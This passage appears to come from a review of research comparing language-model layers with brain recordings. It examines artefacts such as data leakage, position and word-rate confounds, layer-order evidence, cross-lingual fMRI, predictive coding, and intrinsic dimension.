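Suppose the regression's only input is which passage each sentence comes from. It learns the average response to each passage's training sentences, which is 5.5 for passage A and 1 for passage B. These averages predict the responses to the four test sentences with a correlation of 0.98, although the input contains nothing about what any sentence means.

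With a contiguous split, the regression would train on passage A and predict the responses to all of passage B. It could not copy an earlier response to passage B, so it would make the same prediction for all four sentences.

Hadidi and colleagues built a more flexible version of this regression. Its features contain no words, and are similar for samples close together in the same passage, sentence or story and unrelated for samples from different ones. With shuffled splits, these features predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. They accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over half in the sentences and nearly all in the stories.

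With contiguous splits, the features scored zero, as their design guarantees. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell but remained significantly above zero. An earlier paper by the same group, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), reported a similar problem with shuffled splits. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that holding out whole topics, instead of random sentences, halved trained models' scores on the passages.

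Contiguous splits also changed the comparisons between models. Models that read only from left to right no longer had a consistent advantage over bidirectional ones. Among models with contextual embeddings, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with higher alignment scores. Static embeddings still did worse than contextual ones on all three datasets.

Hadidi and colleagues do not extend these conclusions to the whole field. They note that studies with longer, more natural stories often find a link between next-word prediction and alignment. Of the 28 studies of other recordings they reviewed, only the one by Mischler and colleagues used shuffled splits.

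### Position, word rate and word meaning

Even with a contiguous split, a model can still predict brain activity through simple properties of the text. Hadidi and colleagues tested two such properties, position and word rate. Position means a sentence's place in its passage, a word's place in its sentence, or how recently a story began. Word rate is the number of words in each sample. Word rate was irrelevant for the ECoG sentences because every sample was one word.

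These features predicted responses to the ECoG sentences about as well as GPT-2 XL did, and predicted responses to the stories better. They predicted responses to the passages about as well as static embeddings did.

Similar scores don't show that two sets of features predict the same part of the brain's response, so Hadidi and colleagues also fitted them together. They calculated how much of the language model's explained variance the simple features already account for:

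share = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)

R² is the share of the variance in held-out brain activity that a regression explains. If the simple features alone explain 5.0%, the language model alone explains 4.0%, and both together explain 5.6%, then the language model adds 0.6 percentage points to what the simple features explain. The simple features therefore account for 85% of what the language model explains (1 − 0.6/4.0).

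Position, word rate and static embeddings together accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in brain responses to the passages. Position alone accounted for over 80% of the explained variance for the ECoG sentences, and position and word rate together accounted for nearly all of it for the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels for the passages, 4.7% of electrodes for the sentences and no regions for the stories. Three other language models, including a recurrent one, gave similar results.

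Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained on each dataset. Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained network can carry this information. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same position in a passage get similar embeddings. The network also turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so summing the outputs over a sentence gives larger totals for longer sentences.

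Schrimpf and colleagues had interpreted the high scores of untrained models as a sign that the transformer's design makes it more brain-like. These results remove much of the support for that interpretation.

Lin and colleagues found that untrained models larger than GPT-2 XL predict the passages better than sentence position and length alone do. But they divided the passages as Schrimpf and colleagues did, so leakage could explain at least part of this result.

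Position is not necessarily an artefact, though. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. A feature that counts words can predict this rise without explaining it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of position from those of language that changes with position.

Their percentages may also not apply to larger datasets. The ECoG dataset has only 416 words, compared with more than 85,000 per listener in the MEG study. Small datasets put models with wide embeddings at a disadvantage. In the stories, GPT-2 XL explained so little variance that the calculated share is unstable.

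### Can these artefacts change the order of the layers?

Embedding width can't explain why one layer of a transformer peaks later than another, because all its layers have the same width. Shuffled splits are a more serious concern, since they can change which layer matches best. For the passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, and its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. The layer scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of -0.60 to -0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the words of a sentence. In the ECoG data, the correlations were positive, from 0.52 to 0.61.

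This matters most for hierarchy alignment, which depends on the best-matching layers. Mischler and colleagues' results may be less affected than fMRI results would be, because they used intracranial recordings. They could check this by testing on whole held-out stories and conversations.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the order in time that Goldstein and colleagues found, because Hadidi and colleagues list the Goldstein study among those with contiguous splits. Holding out one of the ten Sherlock Holmes stories at a time would rule out leakage in the MEG study.

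Position and word rate are also unlikely to explain the order on their own. Untrained networks carry information about both, yet Raugel and colleagues found no order in them. However, those networks matched the brain only weakly.

Dependencies between neighbouring words are harder to rule out. Schönmann and colleagues studied them with "passive control systems", which carry information about the text but can't predict upcoming words. One was the sound of the audiobook, described by its overall loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. Another was the text itself, represented as a sequence of word embeddings, each lasting as long as the spoken word. They substituted these for the brain recordings and ran the same regression.

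In both systems, as in the podcast's audio, a word's embedding could predict the signal from before the word began. This worked even with random vectors that identified each word but contained nothing about its meaning.

Schönmann and colleagues tried two ways of removing the dependencies. The first, excluding repeated pairs of neighbouring words, did not help. The second was to remove from each embedding everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word's embedding. The resulting embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds. As long as an embedding still identifies "Holmes", a regression can learn that the sound of "Sherlock" often comes before it.

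These dependencies could affect the layer order if shallow and deep layers contain different mixtures of neighbouring words, as in the blending account of the podcast results. The studies of layer order have to use embeddings that each combine several words. Schönmann and colleagues avoided GPT-2's embeddings when they compared predictable and unpredictable words, because this mixing makes the embeddings hard to interpret in time.

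The podcast study's artificial layers and the MEG study's comparison of expected and surprising words test parts of this explanation, but neither shows what order the text alone would produce.

An artificial brain signal with no sequence of processing steps could serve as a control. Researchers could build it from the static embeddings of the words in the Sherlock Holmes stories, using the same response for every feature, with a peak 400 milliseconds after a word begins. They would then add noise until the alignment scores were as low as those in the real recordings.

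The researchers could run the usual MEG analysis on this signal, calculate the temporal score of the nine layers, and repeat this many times with new noise. If scores near 0.99 were common, the real score would be weak evidence of a shared order. If they were rare, the text and the analysis would be unlikely explanations for the real score. These scores would also give a p-value that did not treat neighbouring layers as independent. Because the temporal score ignores how long the delays are, the researchers should also compare the delays in milliseconds.

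Controlling for slowly changing features, such as a passage's topic, requires a different baseline. Researchers could make artificial layers by averaging the static embeddings of the current word and the previous one, two, four or more words. These layers would change at different rates but involve no learned processing of context.

The effect of slow features on peak times is hard to predict. The brain starts responding to earlier words before the current one begins, which favours early lags, but it may also retain slow information for longer, which favours late ones. If the slower artificial layers peaked later in the real MEG recordings, slow features alone could produce an order like the one in language models.

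### Evidence that the match is specific to language

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether a transformer has to learn from language to match the brain. The study compared 16 language models and three models trained on protein sequences with fMRI recordings of six people reading 243 sentences from the passages. The protein models had a similar design to the bidirectional language models and had also learned to fill in missing tokens.

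The protein models scored at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is the estimated noise ceiling, while the weakest language model scored 0.23. This is good evidence that neither the transformer's design nor training to fill in gaps is enough for a strong match.

But the protein models also have a vocabulary of amino acids, so they may not distinguish English words well enough to carry even basic information about a sentence. A language model trained on text with the words in random order would be a closer control, because it would have the same vocabulary but could not learn normal sentence structure.

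Parra also found that the match remained after a reduction to 50 components. Parra reduced the fMRI data, however, whereas Raugel and colleagues reduced the embeddings. The 50 components kept 75% to 80% of the variance. The match therefore does not depend on a huge number of voxels, but this analysis does not test whether wide embeddings have an advantage.

Leakage may have raised the language models' scores. Parra divided the sentences into five folds but does not say whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. Most of the models matched best in their final layers, which is closer to the pattern Hadidi and colleagues found with shuffled splits than to the one with contiguous splits. Leakage could also have widened the gap to the protein models, because only a language model's representations would capture that two sentences are about the same topic.

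Removing information about word positions lowered some scores by up to 0.4. Parra interprets this as a sign that the match depends on sentence structure. Sentence length and similar properties could explain some of the drop, and a model that learned to use positions will also process words less well without them.

López-Cardona and colleagues describe other evidence that the match goes beyond simple features. Merlin and Toneva found that some alignment in language regions remained after they controlled for word-level information and the accuracy of next-word prediction. Like Parra's result, this concerns the strength of the match, not its timing.

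### A stricter protocol

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a protocol called L-PACT, which requires a model to pass four tests:

1. The model predicts held-out brain activity better than both a simple baseline and the best of several stricter controls.
2. The pattern of its matches across recording sites resembles the relations among the sites themselves, more closely than the controls do.
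3. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, mainly worsens predictions of the brain responses linked to that information.
4. The model's score comes close to how well brain recordings predict one another.

The stricter controls include random features of the same width, random features that change as slowly as the model's, text with its words in a different order, and swapped layer labels. A result counts as evidence of alignment only if

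G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ = 1

where each g is 1 if the model passes that test and 0 if it fails. The other two terms are 1 if the result survives the strict controls (c) and appears in repeated recordings (ρ). A single failure makes G zero, however well the model does elsewhere.

Jia applied the protocol to the podcast recordings, another set of intracranial recordings and a set of MEG recordings. None of the 146 final results passed any of the four tests, and Jia attributes all of them to the controls. Some had looked positive at first. In 196 of 414 comparisons, for example, the model beat the simple baseline but not the best strict control.

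Jia concludes that prediction scores alone are not enough to show alignment, but does not conclude that language models and brains are unrelated. This distinction matters because the protocol is demanding. The paper lists eight kinds of strict control for the first test. If a model and eight controls were equally good and differed only by independent noise, the model would come first only one time in nine.

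A bigger concern is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation between predicted and real brain activity, even before the strict controls. Other teams have predicted the same podcast recordings well with language models. The protocol did detect artificial signals, sounds and similarities between brain recordings. But Jia did not first reproduce a well-established language-model result, such as predicting the podcast recordings from static embeddings, so the failures could come partly from how the analysis processed the model's features.

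The protocol also provides little evidence about scale. It covers six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 final results come from one MEG dataset. Jia notes that larger models might pass. The protocol does not measure peak times, so its results do not directly contradict the layer order that Raugel and colleagues found.

The table lists the main artefacts and controls, including the baselines for layer order that nobody seems to have tried:

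| Possible artefact | Control | Studies that applied it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider embeddings | Same number of components or units | AlKhamissi and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | Alignment scores |
| Wider embeddings | Same number of components | Goldstein and colleagues; Raugel and colleagues | Layer order |
| Advantages of size without learning | Untrained copy of each model | Lin and colleagues | Alignment scores |
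| Order from network depth alone | Untrained models | Raugel and colleagues | Layer order |
| Leakage between training and test data | Contiguous splits | Feghhi and colleagues; Hadidi and colleagues | Alignment scores and best layers |
| Position, word rate and static word meaning | Joint regression with simple features | Feghhi and colleagues; Hadidi and colleagues | Alignment scores |
| Dependencies between neighbouring words | Same regression on sounds and word embeddings | Schönmann and colleagues | Prediction before word onset |
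| Gradual shift between two words | Artificial layers that blend two real ones | Goldstein and colleagues | Layer order |
| Order limited to predictable words | Separate analysis of expected and surprising words | Raugel and colleagues | Layer order |
| Match with any trained transformer | Models trained on proteins | Parra | Alignment scores |
| Several artefacts at once | Four tests with strict controls | Jia | Alignment scores and patterns across sites |
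| Repeated layers in small models | Same number of different layers in each model | None known in MEG | Layer order |
| Order produced by the text alone | Artificial brain signal with one fixed delay | None known | Layer order |
| Slowly changing features | Artificial layers that average several words | None known | Layer order |

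## A three-language fMRI test and the competing explanations

The match between language models and the brain may not come from similar stages of processing, even if no artefact explains it. Every layer of a model could carry word meanings, and brain recordings could mostly reflect those meanings. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues examined this possibility using fMRI recordings of people listening to the same story in three languages.

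### One story in English, Mandarin and French

The recordings come from 49 English speakers, 35 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers, who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. The scanner took one image every two seconds. Yang and colleagues averaged the signal within 400 regions of the cortex and 16 structures below it, such as the amygdala.

Their main model was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer that handles all three languages. It received one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. They compared it with FastText, which gives each word a static embedding of 300 numbers. They fitted a ridge regression for each region and tested it on whole ten-minute runs of the story, so leakage between neighbouring sentences can't have inflated the scores.

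The results did not consistently show either pattern expected if BERT's layers corresponded to stages in the brain. Deeper layers should then have best predicted regions later in the pathway, and contextual embeddings should have predicted brain activity better than static ones, especially in regions that combine words into larger meanings.

The researchers compared every pair of layers in every region. In most regions, the two layers in most pairs had similar scores, although embeddings were less alike in layers further apart. The best-matching layers followed no pattern common to the three languages. Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe in Mandarin, in frontal regions in English and at the back of the brain in French.

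FastText predicted brain activity better on average than BERT's last layer in all three languages. In English, the average scores were 0.020 for FastText, 0.016 for BERT's static input embeddings and 0.014 for its last layer. The p-value for FastText's advantage is below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the test treats the 416 regions as largely independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Context still added something. When the researchers fitted BERT's input embeddings and last layer together in English, the last layer explained variance that the input embeddings missed in 46 regions. The reverse was not significant in any region. The variance unique to each is

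U(last) = R²(both) − R²(input)

U(input) = R²(both) − R²(last)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U(last) − U(input) = R²(last) − R²(input). So if only the last layer adds predictive power in a region, it must also predict that region better on its own. The last layer's slightly lower average is hard to reconcile with this unless context improves predictions in some regions and worsens them in others. According to the paper's main text, the last layer did better overall, but the averages in the supplement show the opposite. The 46 regions did not form a clear group of areas known to process context.

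### Word meaning that survives every layer

Yang and colleagues argue that much of the match comes from information that all the layers preserve, such as each word's usual meaning. Each transformer layer adds to the embedding it receives, so the last layer can still contain the input's information about "bank", along with information computed from the sentence. A regression can use the preserved information from any layer and give little weight to the rest.

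On this view, all layers should predict the same regions about equally well, and a good static embedding should do about as well as a contextual one. The brain and the model could each process language in stages without those stages corresponding. This fits the earlier fMRI finding in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* that word meaning accounts for most of the match between model and brain.

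The very low scores limit the evidence that layers predict the brain equally well. FastText's average score was 25% higher than BERT's input embeddings' score, but the region-by-region test found a significant difference in only 24 of 416 regions. The same kind of test could easily miss differences of that size between layers. How the regression modelled the slow blood response also affected the scores more than the choice between BERT's input embeddings and its last layer. One alternative model of this response lowered the last layer's average score from 0.014 to 0.008.

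The researchers checked whether each region's best layer was stable by resampling the participants 5,000 times. In about 90% of regions, the layer that was best in the most resamples was also the original best layer. This is weak evidence of stability because, with 12 layers, a layer could be best more often than any other and still be best in only a fifth of the resamples.

The comparison with FastText also puts contextual embeddings at a disadvantage because it used multilingual BERT, which predicted brain activity less well than the BERT models trained on a single language. The model also received only one sentence of context, although longer context improved the match for the same book in Pasquiou and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues add that *The Little Prince* has simple grammar and a mostly linear plot, so a listener may need little context to interpret each word. A fairer test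 would compare FastText with a single-language model that receives several sentences of context.

### Can fMRI and BERT reveal the order?

fMRI that takes one image every two seconds cannot show an order that unfolds within half a second, because each image mixes early and late responses to several words. Goldstein and colleagues found that all the layers of a model matched activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, but at different moments. In an area like that, fMRI would add the moments together, so every layer would predict the activity about equally well. The three-language result is therefore compatible with a real order in time, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ECoG and MEG may detect effects that fMRI misses. Their result mainly counts against hierarchy alignment, for which the evidence was already mixed.

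The choice of BERT raises a separate problem, because it is bidirectional, and Raugel and colleagues found much lower temporal scores for bidirectional models than for causal ones with MEG. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of layers in English with two causal models, the smallest GPT-2 and Mistral 7B:

| Model | Layers | Pairs of layers | Pairs with no regional difference | Most regions that differed in any pair |
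|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 66 | 92.4% | 1 of 416 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 496 | 75.4% | 58 of 416 |

This partly answers the objection. Reading in both directions can't be the only reason why BERT's layers predict similar regions, because GPT-2's layers do too. But the layers differed more in Mistral, one of the models with a clear layer order in MEG. GPT-2 is also much smaller than any of the nine models in the main MEG comparison, so its layers could be similar because of its size.

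Context may matter even more. If the causal models also received one sentence at a time, a typical word had only about seven words before it. In the MEG data, the temporal score was still rising steeply at that context length, and better models showed a clear advantage in hierarchy alignment only with longer contexts.

The check also counts how many regions differ between layers without measuring whether they differ in the right order. The researchers looked for a progression in the maps and saw none. They could test for a progression more directly by calculating Mistral's hierarchy alignment across the 400 cortical regions, once with one sentence of context and once with several hundred words.

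### Does the match come from predicting words?

Even if preserved word meaning explains much of the match, it is unclear why training on text produces embeddings that fit brain activity so well. One popular answer comes from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Language models also learn by predicting words, and this shared task might lead both to develop similar representations.

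Several findings seem to support this. Models that predict words better often match the brain better. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* found that embeddings of upcoming words predicted brain activity before the words began. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories and found that adding information about future words improved a language model's predictions of brain activity.

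But Schönmann and colleagues found that overlap between neighbouring words can produce this apparent anticipation. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) describes such apparent prediction as a mirage. In his example, the words of "Statue of Liberty" depend on one another, so a brain that represented only the current word could still appear to predict the next one. The brain may still make predictions, but these recordings are much weaker evidence for the theory than they seemed.

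In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, Antonello and Huth challenge the link between prediction accuracy and alignment. They used each of 97 sets of embeddings to predict the fMRI responses of five people who listened to about five hours of stories. The embeddings came from language models, translation models and simpler systems, such as programs that label parts of speech.

They also measured how general each set was. For each set, they compressed static embeddings into the 20 numbers per word that best reconstructed it. They then compared how well these numbers reconstructed the other sets. A set scores highly if the information it depends on is useful for many language tasks.

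| What the embeddings are good at | Correlation with alignment score |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Reconstructing the other sets in general | 0.86 |
| Reconstructing embeddings from an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

Generality predicts the alignment score about as well as next-word prediction does, and the correlations do not differ significantly. The translation result shows why neither correlation can establish a cause. None of the participants spoke fluent German, so the result is not evidence that their brains were translating the stories into it. More likely, embeddings with plenty of linguistic information do well at all of these tasks.

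A comparison of layers within GPT-2 is stronger evidence against prediction as the main explanation. The ability to predict the next word improves almost steadily towards the last layer, but the match with the brain peaks at 60% to 80% of the depth and then drops sharply. Antonello and Huth fitted the ninth and twelfth layers of the smallest GPT-2 together. The ninth layer explained some variance that the twelfth did not, but the twelfth added nothing significant to the ninth. If part of the cortex represented predictions as the last layer does, the last layer should have had an advantage there.

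This test covers only one form of prediction. The brain might predict meanings rather than exact words, or it might use prediction to learn language without representing the predicted word in a form that a weighted sum can read out. The signal could also be too brief for fMRI to detect. Antonello and Huth argue only that good alignment scores are not evidence for predictive coding, and they accept that their results are not evidence against it.

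*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) gives more direct support to the idea of general features. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In this version, the first features capture broad patterns and later ones capture finer details. Models of the brain's language network relied mainly on the first 128 features. "General" here means that a feature accounts for broad variation in the embeddings, which is not quite the same as being useful for many tasks.

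### Intrinsic dimension and abstraction

Hong and colleagues explained why the best-matching layer moves by describing two phases, in which a model first composes meaning and then predicts the next word. Cheng and colleagues build on these phases to explain why the middle layers match brain activity best. They argue that the match comes from the first phase, which they call abstraction, and they use intrinsic dimension as a sign of where it takes place.

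Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a set of points varies, however many coordinates describe each point. A train on a winding mountain railway has a latitude, a longitude and a height, but its distance along the track determines all three, so its possible positions have an intrinsic dimension of 1. The points in a mountain meadow also have three coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, a language model's layer may represent each word with 4,096 numbers that vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

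The dimension can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within a distance r of any point grows in proportion to rᵈ. Let r₁ be the distance to a point's k-th nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its 2k-th nearest. Going from r₁ to r₂ doubles the number of neighbours, so

(r₂ / r₁)ᵈ = 2, which gives d = log 2 / log(r₂ / r₁)

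On the railway, you have to go twice as far to reach twice as many neighbours, so d is 1. In the meadow, you only have to go 1.41 times as far, so d is 2. A distance ratio of about 1.07 would mean roughly 10 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues statistically combined such ratios over 10,000 passages of 20 words each.

They calculated the intrinsic dimension and surprisal of every layer in six language models. A layer's surprisal measures how improbable the actual next token is according to a prediction read out from that layer, so low surprisal means good prediction. They compared both measures with alignment scores for fMRI recordings of three people listening to 20 hours of stories, and for the ECoG podcast recordings.

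The table gives the rank correlations across the layers of each model. If abstraction explains the match, the correlations with intrinsic dimension should be close to 1. If prediction explains it, those with surprisal should be close to -1. An asterisk marks significant correlations.

| Model | Intrinsic dimension, fMRI | Surprisal, fMRI | Intrinsic dimension, ECoG | Surprisal, ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
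| OPT 125M | 0.90* | -0.62* | 0.97* | -0.15 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.82* | -0.82* | 0.97* | -0.41* |
| OPT 13B | 0.85* | -0.83* | 0.82* | -0.53* |
| Pythia 160M | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83* | -0.61* |
| Pythia 410M | 0.91* | -0.39 | 0.88* | -0.60* |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.94* | -0.27 | 0.88* | 0.33 |

Intrinsic dimension tracks the fMRI scores better than surprisal overall, although the two do about equally well in the two larger OPT models. Surprisal also doesn't identify the layer that best matches the brain. It was always lowest in the last layer, but the match was best between 40% and 70% of the way through the model, usually at or next to the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension.

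However, intrinsic dimension and alignment with the fMRI recordings both tend to rise towards the middle layers and then fall. Any other property with that shape would also correlate with alignment, and neighbouring layers are too similar to count as independent evidence. Changes during training are more informative. In Pythia 6.9B, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension moved during training and settled at layer 13, which also matched the recordings best. Layer position alone therefore does not determine where intrinsic dimension peaks.

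*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports that the change from abstraction to prediction is clearest in OPT 1.3B. That model's match with the brain peaks at layer 17, where its prediction error begins to fall sharply. The change is more gradual in Pythia.

The relationship is not exact in every setting. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compared embeddings of image captions with activity in the visual cortex. In both language models for which it reports this analysis, the match peaked just after the last phase of high dimension.

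A high intrinsic dimension is also not enough to produce a match. Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and transformed these vectors into features of increasing dimension. The features' fMRI scores levelled off at about 0.04, while layers of trained models with a lower intrinsic dimension scored above 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. When they trained WavLM, a speech model, to predict fMRI responses, its intrinsic dimension rose along with the amount of information about meaning. This supports a connection between fMRI prediction, intrinsic dimension and meaning, but the training changed all three at once, so the experiment can't show which depends on which.

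### Why the three-language study disagrees

In multilingual BERT, however, Yang and colleagues found that neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension followed the alignment scores across layers. Surprisal fell with depth and dropped sharply in the last layer, while intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12. The shape of the alignment scores is unclear, because the paper describes them as U-shaped but also reports that the middle layers performed better, which would be an inverted U.

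This result shows that the link does not extend to every model and recording. It is weaker evidence against abstraction itself, because the two studies differ in several ways:

- Multilingual BERT fills in missing words, while the six models in the table predict the next one.
- Yang and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension on words from *The Little Prince*, while Cheng and colleagues used varied text so that the measure would describe a layer's general role.
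- The alignment scores in the three-language study were much lower, which leaves little reliable variation between layers to explain.

Testing multilingual BERT on the 20 hours of fMRI recordings would show whether the model or the data caused the disagreement. If the model's intrinsic dimension still did not follow its alignment scores, the abstraction account would apply only to some kinds of language model.

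The abstraction account also makes a timing prediction that MEG could test. If only the layers up to the peak in intrinsic dimension resemble stages of the brain's processing, the order of the layers should match the order of brain responses clearly before the peak and more weakly after it. Raugel and colleagues could calculate separate temporal scores for the layers before and after the peak, using more than nine layers so that each group has enough. A strong match in both groups would suggest that the later layers also correspond to something in the brain, or that slowly changing context produces the order.

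### Training models to lose the match

All of these comparisons between existing models or layers are correlational. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead changed how well a model matches the brain and measured the effect on its language abilities. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Their two sets of fMRI recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories.

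The researchers attached a component to each model that learned to predict the fMRI recordings from the model's embeddings. Normally, training would also adjust the model to make the recordings easier to predict. They reversed that adjustment, so the model learned embeddings from which brain activity was harder to predict, while they continued to train it to predict words.

As a control, they trained a second version the same way but shuffled the fMRI images so that the images no longer corresponded to the text. They compared the two versions only if the first matched the brain significantly less well than the control and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, six of the eight participants met both conditions.

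The researchers then tested both versions on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to predict labels, such as parts of speech, from the model's embeddings. These tests measure what information the embeddings contain, not how well the model answers questions or writes.

Across all the tests, the version that had lost its match did worse more often than the control did (p < 0.05). The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). GPT-2's results for the stories, where the training had reduced the match less, were inconsistent. The losses seemed largest for grammar and meaning, but no single area of language showed a significant difference when the researchers averaged over all models and recordings.

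This is evidence that the match depends on information that matters for language. It also counts against explaining the match by word prediction alone, since the match weakened without a detectable loss in word prediction. The result fits the general-features account well, because if brain activity reflects features useful for many language tasks, removing the information that predicts this activity should slightly damage many abilities.

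Merlin and Toneva also conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for linguistic competence, but their control is too weak to support this. Shuffled images have no consistent relationship with the text, so the reversed training has little information to remove from the control model. The version trained on unshuffled images may have done worse because it lost more information about language. A better control would remove something else that the model's embeddings predict as well as they predict the brain images, such as the embeddings of a translation model. If that damaged the model just as much, the loss of ability would not be specific to brain alignment.

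The researchers also trained models to match the brain better. These models did better than the control in every combination of model and recordings, and better than the original models, which had received no extra training, in most combinations. The comparison with the original models is more relevant to whether brain data can improve a language model, because the control's own extra training might have harmed it.
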